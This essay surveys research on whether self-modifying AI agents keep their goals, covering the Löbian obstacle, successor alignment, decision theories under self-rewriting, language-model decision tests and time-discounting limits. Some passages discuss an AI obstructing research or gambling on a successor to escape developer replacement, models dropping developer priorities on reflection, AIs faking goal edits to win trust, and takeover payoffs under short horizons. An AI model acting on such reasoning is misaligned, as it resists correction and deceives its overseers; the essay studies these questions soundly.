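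The courier can get around the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true. A courier that reasons in T₁ can prove step 2 about T, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T. Repeating the construction gives T₂, T₃ and so on. But a courier that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve only a hundred such rewrites in a row, and each successor can prove less than the one before.

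Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described constructions in which the approvals never run out, such as an endless descending sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one sound, but they considered the puzzle only partly solved. An agent can also trust its successors too much, as Yudkowsky showed with what he called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the courier has to service its van once, on any day it likes. If it can prove that its successor will do it, it can leave the job undone. The successor can reason the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever services the van.

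Another approach replaces proof with probability. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, refines them over time, and in the long run treats its own later estimates as reliable. The paper presents a theory of belief, so it doesn't settle which successor an agent should install. But the Löbian obstacle applies only to agents that require proof. A courier that would accept a successor after a thousand safe test runs can install it, at the risk of being wrong.

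### An AI's alignment problem with its successor

A trained AI system has a more practical reason to distrust a successor, which is that the successor might have different goals. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a system able to improve itself would face the same alignment problem with its successor that people face with AI. A more capable successor with different goals would compete with the original for resources and probably win.

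The original could try to copy its objective into the successor. Salib imagines a system trained to make paper clips. If its objective rewards only the clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that objective has a reason to get rid of the original. Giving both systems a shared reward signal doesn't solve the problem, because a trained system may have learned a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

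In an experiment that Salib cites, a system earned reward for opening chests. Each chest took one key, and there were always fewer keys than chests. When the experimenters then provided twice as many keys as chests, the system kept collecting keys it had no use for. In the same way, the paper-clip maker may have come to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same reward may come to value casting it. The original can't simply copy its goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

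Whether this would stop self-improvement depends on the order in which AI systems become able to recognise the risk, improve themselves and align a successor. Salib expects the abilities to appear in that order. GPT-4 could already explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine-learning research, and nobody has solved alignment. In that case, a system of roughly human ability would recognise the risk and choose not to improve itself, so progress would level off for a time, at least if the decision were up to the AI systems. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, systems could improve themselves without a pause, but Salib thinks people would then be about to solve alignment too.

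Salib considers several objections. An AI might run millions of exact copies of itself, which would share its goals. But if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy is a rival, and a large group of copies may behave in ways that none of them wants. An AI might instead build faster hardware and leave its program alone. Salib accepts that this is less risky, but thinks a much faster system could still develop new priorities. Finally, competition might push each AI to improve itself even if all of them would rather not. He replies that AI systems may cooperate more easily than people do, since they could show one another their code and there would be few of them at first.

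The argument barely applies to small repairs. The courier's new route planner changes how it searches but not its objective, so there is little to align. Retraining the whole system is riskier, but the system may still find the risk worth taking. Suppose the courier's future deliveries are worth 90 to it, and a successor would double that value if it shared the courier's goal and produce none if it did not. The courier gains on average if the chance of a shared goal is above one half. If its developers are going to replace it tomorrow with something unrelated, keeping the old program is worth nothing after that, so even a slim chance of a shared goal justifies retraining. Salib mentions replacement as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research, but it is equally a reason for them to gamble on a successor.

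### Small errors of judgement

Once an agent accepts less than proof, it will sometimes misjudge a rewrite. Everitt and colleagues proved that an ideal agent keeps acting well by its original objective, and one might expect a nearly ideal agent to do nearly as well. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this depends on what is wrong with the agent. They model four imperfections:

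- the agent sometimes chooses an option that is up to ε worse than the best one
- its utility function is slightly wrong
- its beliefs about the environment are slightly wrong
- it discounts the future too steeply

The paper measures misalignment at a given step by how much of the still attainable value the agent will lose. Of the imperfections it considers, only poor choice lets this loss grow exponentially.

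At the start, the agent may accept any plan whose value is within ε of the best. A loss of δ at step t lowers that value by only γ^(t−1) × δ, so the agent may accept a loss at step t as large as ε/γ^(t−1). This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could lose.

Suppose the courier gets a utility of 1 for each day's delivery and deliveries always succeed. With γ = 0.9, its whole future is worth 10. If it can overlook losses of up to ε = 0.1, it might install a successor that works perfectly for 44 days and never makes another delivery. This flaw reduces the value of the courier's future by 10 × 0.9^44 today, which is just under 0.1, but by the full 10 on day 45. A courier with the same ε that could not rewrite itself would make a new choice on day 45 and again lose at most 0.1.

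The other three imperfections don't build up this way. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still makes the best choices according to that function, so it has no reason to install a successor whose function is further off. The same goes for wrong beliefs and a wrong discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an agent loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10 from an error of 0.01 in its utility function, however long it runs, and at most about 1.65 from an error of 0.01 in its beliefs. But if an agent with any of these faults also chooses poorly, the exponential loss becomes possible again.

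Impatience makes the deterioration faster. With ε still at 0.1, the limit allows a total loss by step 6 if γ is 0.5, but only after almost 700 steps if γ is 0.99.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will do this badly. Like Everitt and colleagues, they assume that the agent can modify itself without limit. They also assume that its errors have a fixed maximum size and that no human operator corrects it. They expect that a model with random errors could give quite different results. The deterioration matters less if the discount factor reflects what the designers care about, since they would then give little weight to distant losses too. It is serious if they care about the long run and chose steep discounting only to keep the calculations manageable.

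### When reflection unsettles priorities

An agent may also change its priorities in the middle of a task, without setting out to design a successor. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way this could happen to language models. It describes an agent on a long task as holding a stack of aims, with its overall goal at the top, its strategies below that and its current step at the bottom. To do well, the agent has to know when to drop a strategy that isn't working and think again from a higher level.

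They suggest an ideal rule for this, called the counterfactual priority change criterion. The agent should step back whenever rethinking some item on the stack, given everything it now knows, would change what it does next. If it steps back sooner, it wastes time working out the same plan again, and if it steps back later, it wastes time on a plan it will abandon.

The rule applies to a model's highest priorities as well as its lowest. Suppose a model treats its developers' wishes as its highest priority but would drop that priority if it ever examined it. Dropping it would change what the model does next, so the rule requires the model to examine it. A model could therefore become misaligned just by getting better at planning. Such a model's alignment was not reflectively stable, meaning that the model would not keep it if given the choice. This danger arises only if the model examines its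 priorities roughly when the rule requires and has priorities it would change on reflection.

Lucassen and colleagues looked for early signs of both. In one test, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring first, but chose equations for which factoring would fail. They recorded when each model switched to the quadratic formula. They also interrupted the working at intervals to ask the model whether it should switch. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to answer yes just before it switched, much as the rule would predict. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

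In a second test, models chose repeatedly among three options with average payoffs of 50, 100 and 150 and varying amounts of noise. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, none of the three versions of GPT-4 consistently beat the others, and no model reliably settled on the best option.

In the third test, on priorities, the researchers asked the models which of two cards they would rather have in the strategy game Dominion, and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could exploit a model with such preferences by charging it a small fee for each swap until it had its original card back. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six versions of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

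Lucassen and colleagues conclude that both risk factors may increase with capability, but they call the results very preliminary. Different wordings of the question about switching gave quite different answers, and the researchers had no good way to choose among the wordings. The card test is also ambiguous. GPT-4 had fewer inconsistent preferences to begin with, which could mean that stronger models are developing stable and obedient priorities, or that they are moving towards priorities that people will find hard to correct. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. This is consistent with the GPT-4 result, but it can be interpreted in the same two ways.

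Removing a cycle from a ranking of cards is also very different from abandoning a goal. The model is correcting what looks like a mistake by its own standards, and nothing in the test gave it a reason to turn against its developers. A more direct test would give a model a long task in which one of its trained priorities interferes, and record whether it reconsiders that priority and whether it then keeps it.

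## Would losses lead an agent to adopt a different decision theory?

The courier that paid the bridge keeper 8 a day lost money because the keeper could read its program. Better beliefs or a faster search would not have prevented the loss. To stop such losses, the courier would have to change its decision theory or its goals.

### Losing because of how one decides

The standard example of such a loss is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. The agent knows that a predictor with an excellent record has already forecast its choice. It also knows that she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

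*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates the two arguments that Nozick found. One is that the agent should take only the opaque box, because the predictor will probably have foreseen the choice, so an agent that takes only that box will probably find the million in it and an agent that takes both will probably find it empty. The other is that the agent should take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and, whatever they are, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

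Each argument relies on a decision theory. Under both theories, agents should maximise expected utility, but the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the theories differ on whether the circumstances used to evaluate an act must be probabilistically independent of it or only causally independent. In evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent treats its own act as evidence about those circumstances, whereas in causal decision theory (CDT), it considers only what the act would bring about.

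Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. For an EDT agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent assigns a probability q to the million already being in the box, and its choice can't change q. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so it takes both. The theories disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, because an EDT agent then prefers one box.

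A CDT agent that opens an empty box has stronger evidence that the predictor is accurate, so it will have a lower q next time. But taking both boxes will still be worth $1,000 more than taking one, so it will take both again, however often it loses.

A second example, Parfit's hitchhiker, comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert. He is good at reading people and will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $100 on arrival. If she follows CDT, she won't pay once she is in town, because she is already safe and paying gains her nothing. The driver can tell this and leaves her in the desert. She wouldn't pay if she followed EDT either, because once she is in town, paying is no longer evidence about whether the driver will rescue her.

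### A rewrite at seven in the morning

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will play Newcomb's problem twice at noon, with different predictors. One will scan its program at 8 a.m. The other scanned it at 6 a.m. and has already filled her boxes. If the agent evaluates its options at 7 a.m. by their causal effects, they are worth:

| | Keep CDT | Install a one-boxing program |
|---|---|---|
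| Scan at 8 a.m. | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Scan at 6 a.m. | 1,000,000q + 1,000 | 1,000,000q |

The new program will cause the 8 a.m. predictor to fill her box, but it can't affect what the other predictor did an hour ago. The agent therefore installs a successor that takes one box in the 8 a.m. predictor's game and both boxes in the other predictor's game. Decision theorists call such a successor "son of CDT".

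In the rewrite condition, the gain G is $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 for each game in which the prediction has not yet been made, and p is the chance of such a game. As with other rewrites, a loss matters only as evidence, so an agent that can foresee these games has reason to change its decision theory before playing any of them.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows the same effect with an agent that will be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Before it is copied, a CDT agent sees that both players will run whatever program it installs. It expects to get 1 if it remains a CDT agent and 2 if it becomes a cooperator, so it rewrites itself.

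If the agent can rewrite itself only after it has been copied, it declines to, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. The agent's preferences haven't changed, and both players will still make the same choice, but the agent now counts only effects that start after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent at time t would want to install a program that forever does what would have been best, judged by the causal effects starting at t.

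### Blackmail that starts in the past

That successor would remain vulnerable to anyone who got information about the agent before the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that has grown rich on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher has a virus that would cost each of them $150 million, and the AI could stop it only by paying him $100 million. He is very cautious, so he releases the virus only if he is sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the agent could rewrite itself before he obtained its code, it would commit to refusing, and he would not release the virus.

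In the version called retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's original code when the AI gets its chance to rewrite itself, and he decides afterwards whether to release the virus. He uses the original code to predict whether the AI will commit to refusing. The AI would be better off as the kind of agent that commits, but a CDT agent treats his prediction as independent of what it chooses now. If he predicts that it will commit, he won't release the virus, whatever it does. If he predicts that it won't, he will release the virus, and an AI that has committed loses 150 instead of 100. By this reasoning a commitment can only do harm, so the AI doesn't make one, and the researcher blackmails it.

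An earlier chance to rewrite wouldn't help, because the researcher would still be working from the original code. Soares and Fallenstein add that a CDT agent certain of being blackmailed either way would pay $49 million to stop someone else from making the commitment for it.

Son of CDT is hard to describe in general. A common summary is that it takes account of predictions made after 7 a.m. as an ideal reasoner would, and treats earlier ones causally. This summary is accurate if other agents care only about what the successor does. But at 7 a.m. the CDT agent picks whichever program would cause the best results, and that depends on which other agents are around. If a rich eccentric rewarded agents for choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, the best successor might choose alphabetically. The successor's program might also have no simple description.

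Opinions also differ on whether designers should worry about this. Some argue that designers could build a CDT agent and let it find its own successor, since anyone who trusts its other decisions should trust this one too. Others reply that designers would then be relying on a successor they understand much less well than CDT, and would leave it vulnerable to anyone with a copy of the original code.

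Other agents might try to exploit the successor as they would have exploited its parent. Suppose a CDT agent must propose how to split $10 with another party, and neither gets anything if the other party refuses. If the other party has visibly committed itself to refusing less than $9.99, the CDT agent offers $9.99. To exploit the successor in the same way, the other party would have to recognise that it came from a CDT agent. But an agent can create others in many indirect ways, so the other party might have to make the same demand of every AI whose designers had ever reasoned causally.

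### Theories without a starting time

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes a theory in which the time of the prediction makes no difference. The agent chooses whichever output of its decision procedure would have the best results, taking into account every place that output is computed, including a predictor's earlier calculation. This agent takes one box from both predictors, pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer. It could cooperate with itself at earlier and later time steps for the same reason.

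In the paper's blackmail case, Fiona, an agent using functional decision theory, holds a letter demanding $1,000. She reasons that if her decision procedure refused, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and sent no letter, so she refuses. If she paid on receiving such letters, she would get more of them, although refusing seems to ignore the one in her hand. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, the theory is reflectively stable in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem. Outside fair problems, the agent could have a reason to switch, for example if someone punished every user of functional decision theory.

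In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent chooses a whole policy before it takes its observations into account. Soares and Fallenstein show that this alone enables a causal reasoner to refuse ordinary blackmail but not retro-blackmail. To refuse retro-blackmail, the agent must also treat the researcher's calculation as depending on the output of its own algorithm, which is Dai's second idea. In 2015 nobody had a satisfactory way to work out what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it doesn't give. Updateless agents also pay in cases such as counterfactual mugging, where they have already seen that paying gains them nothing.

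A CDT agent wouldn't turn itself into an agent of either kind if it expected to meet the predictor who had scanned it at 6 a.m. It would calculate that leaving her second box behind would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing.

### Changing goals to be believed

Parfit's traveller could get her lift without giving up CDT. If she could make herself feel so guilty about broken promises that she would rather lose $100 than break one, paying would be her best choice once she reached town, and the driver would see that. An AI could do the same by editing its utility function.

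Suppose an AI that cares only about paperclips needs help from Alice and promises her a reward. Her help would bring it 10 paperclips, and the reward would use up 3. But once she has helped, the AI would rather keep the 3. Alice knows this and refuses to help. The AI therefore adds a term to its utility function that subtracts 5 whenever it breaks a promise, and shows her the code. Now it will give her the reward, because breaking the promise would save 3 paperclips but subtract 5 from its utility. Alice helps, and the AI ends up with 7 more paperclips than it would have had with its old goal.

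Like the agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, this AI is an exception to goal preservation. It can't get the same result by keeping its old goal and behaving better, because Alice responds to the goal itself. Omohundro allowed for such exceptions, giving the example of an agent that adds a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms it, so that opponents will believe its threats.

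An AI would usually make such a change only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and they can observe at least part of its new function. An AI that was much more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to reassure them. An AI that does need trust would gain even more by faking the change. Alice should therefore ask for evidence that is hard to forge, such as code simple enough for her to check.

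A series of these changes can lead an AI to work against its original goal. Suppose the paperclip maker forms an alliance with an AI that wants thumbtacks, and as part of the deal, each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that wants to make thumbtacks and destroy paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their mixed goal, peace might bring enough extra thumbtacks to make up for losing every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maker now destroys paperclips, even though each change served the goal it had at the time. It could have allowed itself only later changes that served its original goal, but its partner might then have trusted it less.

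### Is CDT at fault?

Defenders of CDT can accept that a CDT agent would rewrite itself and still deny that this counts against the theory. The usual objection to two-boxers is "why ain'cha rich?", which David Lewis used as a title. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, gives the two-boxers' basic answer as "what can we do, if irrationality is rewarded?"

On this view, a one-boxer who leaves with a million could have had $1,000 more, and a two-boxer who finds an empty box could not have won the million by choosing differently. The predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly. Someone might likewise offer a million dollars to anyone who sincerely believed that the moon was made of cheese. The belief would be worth acquiring, but it would still be false. So a CDT agent can be rational when it installs a one-boxing successor at 7 a.m., even though the successor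 chooses irrationally at noon.

Critics have also tried to use the argument for taking both boxes against CDT. The philosopher Arif Ahmed uses a game called Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

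On one version of CDT, the agent takes one box and then bets that the predictor was right. It gains $125 if she predicted this and loses $75 if she didn't. If it had taken both boxes and bet that she was wrong, it would have gained $175 in the first case and lost $25 in the second, which is $50 better in each. The agent therefore knowingly follows the worse plan, which is the objection that causal theorists make to one-boxing.

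The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that the agent can't choose between whole plans. When it picks a box, it doesn't control its later bet, so it should treat that bet like the act of another agent. Similarly, two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. This is a good defence of an agent that must make its choices one at a time. But an agent that can rewrite itself does control its later choices, because it can install the code that will make them. The defence is therefore consistent with a CDT agent replacing CDT as soon as it can.

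Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents that cannot bind themselves to future choices. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham shows that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

Spohn sided with the two-boxers for decades, until their answer began to sound self-pitying to him. He now argues that CDT, properly applied, favours taking one box. He models his argument on the toxin puzzle, in which a scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scan at midnight determines who gets the money, and they don't have to drink the toxin to keep it. People who leave the decision until noon won't drink. But if someone can decide before midnight and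 refuse to reconsider, that decision causes both the scan result and the drinking, and the best decision is to drink.

Spohn thinks that a one-boxer's decision can likewise cause both the prediction and the act. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) similarly holds that CDT and EDT agents misunderstand the causal structure of the problem. Spohn concedes that his solution has a weak point, because it requires the agent to have been committed to one box before it thought about the question. This requirement is less strange for a computer program, whose code may settle what it will do long before anyone shows it the boxes.

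### Learning by trial and error

An agent can work out son of CDT only if it foresees the problems it will face. Many AI systems learn by trial and error instead, and they may end up with a different procedure. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers an agent that repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts each choice with 99% accuracy, this agent will average about $990,000 when it takes one box and $11,000 when it takes both, so it will learn to take one box, as an EDT agent would. The result, whose proof Oesterheld calls trivial, means that a learner can come to behave like an EDT agent without considering decision theory.

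*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) reaches a different result because its predictor foresees only the learner's policy. If the learner chooses at random, the predictor knows the probability of each choice but not which one the learner will make. Bell and colleagues think this is more realistic for AI, since people can read a program's probabilities in its source code. In their motivating example, a self-driving car may be safer on any one day if it drives carefully, but once other drivers know that such cars are always careful, they cut in front of them.

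In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. If the learner takes one box with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x. On average one box then pays 10x and both pay 10x + 5. The average reward for the whole policy is

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x.

Always taking one box is therefore the best policy, earning 10 compared with 5 for always taking both. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also concludes that one-boxing is optimal once the problem is formalized this way.

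But the learners that Bell and colleagues study keep a separate estimate for each action, as the Q-learning courier did. At x = 0.9, the estimates approach 9 for one box and 14 for both, so the learner takes both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and both estimates fall. The estimate for taking both is still 5 higher, and more experience reinforces that difference, so the learner ends up taking both every time. Its reward is then 5, half of what it could have had.

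More generally, such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose every action is the best available given that the learner follows that policy. This holds if the learner keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the action with the highest estimate. If it stops exploring early, it might settle on taking one box because it hasn't found out that taking both yields more. Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid the problem because they compare the policies' payoffs, 10 and 5, directly.

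Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will wait for it there. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Whichever city it favours becomes the more dangerous one, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability one half. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't settle on that policy. A learner does better with a softer rule that gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates. In a variant where the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability two thirds, simulated learners using this rule settled on that policy reliably if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even learners using the softer rule almost surely never settle.

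Learning to act like an EDT agent doesn't prevent blackmail either. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict what the AI will do. He demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. An EDT agent that receives the demand pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Before any demand arrives, a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while a policy of refusing has an expected cost of only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. A trial-and-error learner that compared only the times it received a demand would find losses of $100 million after paying and $150 million after refusing, so it would learn to pay.

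When people score an AI's choices, their own decision theory matters too. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer, and shows that either the agent's decision theory or the overseer's may describe the agent's behaviour, depending on the situation. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an overseer who scored choices by their causal expected value, before seeing what was in the boxes, would reward an AI for taking both.

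### How language models answer

Language models give mixed answers to problems of this kind. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to them. Without the score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

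GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%, and tended to reason, as a CDT agent would, that the other player was a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials when the score was 80%, but in none when it was 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples for each setting, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between GPT-5.4 mini and the six cooperating models is too large to be chance.

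The written reasoning of the models that cooperated mostly concerned their own payoffs rather than generosity. At high scores, it often included the argument that similar players will choose alike. How similar the players must be for cooperation to be the better choice depends on what a player expects the other to do when it doesn't match the player's choice. Suppose the game uses Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs and the other player matches with probability x. If it otherwise defects, cooperating yields an average of 2x and defecting yields 1, so cooperation is better when x is above 50%. If it otherwise does the opposite, defecting yields an average of 3 − 2x, so cooperation is better only when x is above 75%. The models usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect.

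The LessWrong post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* tested models from early 2026 on Newcomb's problem and on the Smoking Lesion, where a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke but smoking itself is harmless. CDT agents smoke, while simple EDT agents abstain because smoking is evidence that they have the gene. The models took one box and smoked, which fits functional decision theory better than either CDT or simple EDT. But both problems are famous, so the models may have been repeating answers from their training data.

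The post also cites a December 2024 study by Oesterheld and others, in which more capable models were more likely to take one box. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found a similar trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, where more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. These are correlations between models that differ in many ways, and none of the models had lost anything by deciding causally. To test more directly whether losses change a model's decision theory, researchers could have it play Newcomb's problem repeatedly for real rewards and then let it choose the instructions for its next game.

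Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores that were random noise. A dishonest opponent could exploit such a model by making up a high score and then defecting.

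## Would an agent remove a time limit from its own objective?

An agent that cares only about the next few minutes has no reason to pursue a plan that produces results next year, so some people have suggested making AI systems short-sighted to keep them harmless. One proposal, from an internet forum, would give an experimental AI a very short half-life of utility, which is the delay that halves the value of a result. Suppose the AI makes paperclips. The Earth contains about 6 × 10^27 grams of matter, and the proposer valued taking over the world at roughly 10^30 paperclips, to allow for the benefit of working undisturbed. Since 2^100 is also about 10^30, a takeover that needs more than 100 half-lives would be worth no more to the AI than about one paperclip today. With a half-life of one second, it would ignore any plan that took much longer than 100 seconds. Developers could lengthen the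 half-life as they came to trust the system.

One reader objected that a competent AI would notice the time limit interfering with its goals, as weakness of will does for a person, and would work to fix it. The proposer replied that discounting later results is part of the AI's goals. An AI that wants results now won't make itself more patient, because its successor would then give up results now for results later.

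The courier example supports the reply. Suppose the courier's half-life is one day, so that γ = 0.5, and it can have 10 today or 30 in three days. The 30 is worth 30 × 0.5³ = 3.75 today, so the courier takes the 10. A patient successor would wait for the 30, which is a loss of 6.25 by the courier's current weights, so the courier would refuse to become patient even if the change took no resources.

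The objection does apply to a time limit that lies outside the objective. A chess program may search only six moves ahead even though its objective is to win the game. A deeper search would help it win, so if the program could rewrite itself, it would have a reason to search further. The same goes for a courier that values every future delivery but plans only two days ahead. Designers who want a lasting limit therefore have to put it in the objective.

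The estimate of 100 half-lives is also less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that the AI must give up something now for a takeover whose entire benefit comes at the end. If the AI gives up nothing by starting the plan, it may start it anyway. If it can invest what it makes, a long project can consist of short steps that are each worthwhile. With a half-life of one second and resources that double every half-second, each second of investment multiplies the output by four while only halving the weight the AI gives it. A larger prize would also justify a longer wait, about 133 half-lives for 10^40 paperclips. But none of this gives the AI a reason to change the half-life.

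The proposer added the condition that a ten-second wait must always reduce a reward's value by the same proportion, whether the wait begins now or in ten minutes. Otherwise the AI will alter itself to make its future choices agree with its present ones.

### Which time limits are stable

The economist Robert Strotz reached this condition in 1955. He studied sliding discount functions, in which the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is in time. He showed that among these, only geometric discounting is time-consistent, meaning that the best plan now will still be best later if nothing unexpected happens.

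Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

The agent is time-consistent exactly when its weights at any later time are the original weights multiplied by a common positive factor. This condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. To see why it is also necessary, suppose the agent must choose between one reward on one date and another on a later date, with the sizes set so that it is exactly indifferent at time 1. If it is time-consistent, it must still be indifferent at time k, so the two weights must have the same ratio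 as before. This holds for every pair of dates, so all the weights must have changed by the same factor.

To derive Strotz's result, let w(n) be the weight of a reward n days away. A reward that is n + 1 days away today will be n days away tomorrow, so the condition becomes w(n) = α × w(n + 1) for every n. Each weight is therefore 1/α times the one before, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α.

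If the weights don't have to shift forward as time passes, many more objectives are time-consistent, because designers can assign any fixed list of weights to calendar dates. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses this kind of discounting and divides the weights by a common total at each step, which doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. This has the following consequences for the common kinds of time limit.

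| Limit in the objective | Effect of time passing on the ranking of plans | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Steep geometric discounting | None | Keep the limit |
| Fixed deadline | None | Keep the limit |
| Sliding window | Later rewards come into view | Turn the window into a deadline |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Nearby rewards gain too much | Become more patient |
| Current step only | It had no ranking of later plans | Nothing either way |

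### A window that hardens into a deadline

An agent's preferences can change over time if it gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next, but none to later rewards. For example, it might have to choose between a reward of 2 at step 2 and a reward of 3 at step 3. At step 1, it prefers the reward of 2 because it gives no weight to step 3. At step 2, it gives full weight to both rewards, so it prefers the reward of 3.

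An agent that foresees this at step 1 expects to end up with nothing it now values. It would give up any amount of reward less than 2 to bind itself to the earlier reward. The simplest way is to install a successor that always gives weight 1 to steps 1 and 2 and weight 0 to every later step, which turns the window into a fixed deadline at the end of step 2.

This agent does rewrite its time limit, but it replaces a moving limit with a fixed one instead of removing it. Suppose developers build a courier that always cares about the next seven days, and they expect it to work for years. If it can rewrite itself on the first Monday, it has reason to install a successor that cares only about that first week. By the following Monday, the successor is indifferent to everything and no longer useful to the developers.

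An agent with a sliding window can do very badly if it never notices the problem. Lattimore and Hutter give an example that amounts to a fee the courier can collect only once. The fee is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on. A courier with a two-day window sees each day that tomorrow's fee is higher, so it keeps planning to collect tomorrow and never collects anything. A courier with geometric discounting and γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 on the third day, because after that the discount outweighs the rise in the fee.

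Chess programs that search to a fixed depth also use such a window. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious problems seem rare in games, presumably because few games reward this kind of delay.

### Hyperbolic discounting makes an agent more patient

Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight of a reward falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly as the delay grows. Experimenters have often found this pattern in people. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day.

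Suppose the weights are 1/(1 + delay) and the agent must choose between 10 at time 10 and 12 at time 11. At time 0, the 10 is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the 12 is worth 12/12 = 1, so the agent prefers to wait for the 12. At time 10, the 10 is worth 10 and the 12 is worth 12/2 = 6, so the agent will take the 10. The two values are equal at time 6. The agent prefers the 12 before then and the 10 afterwards.

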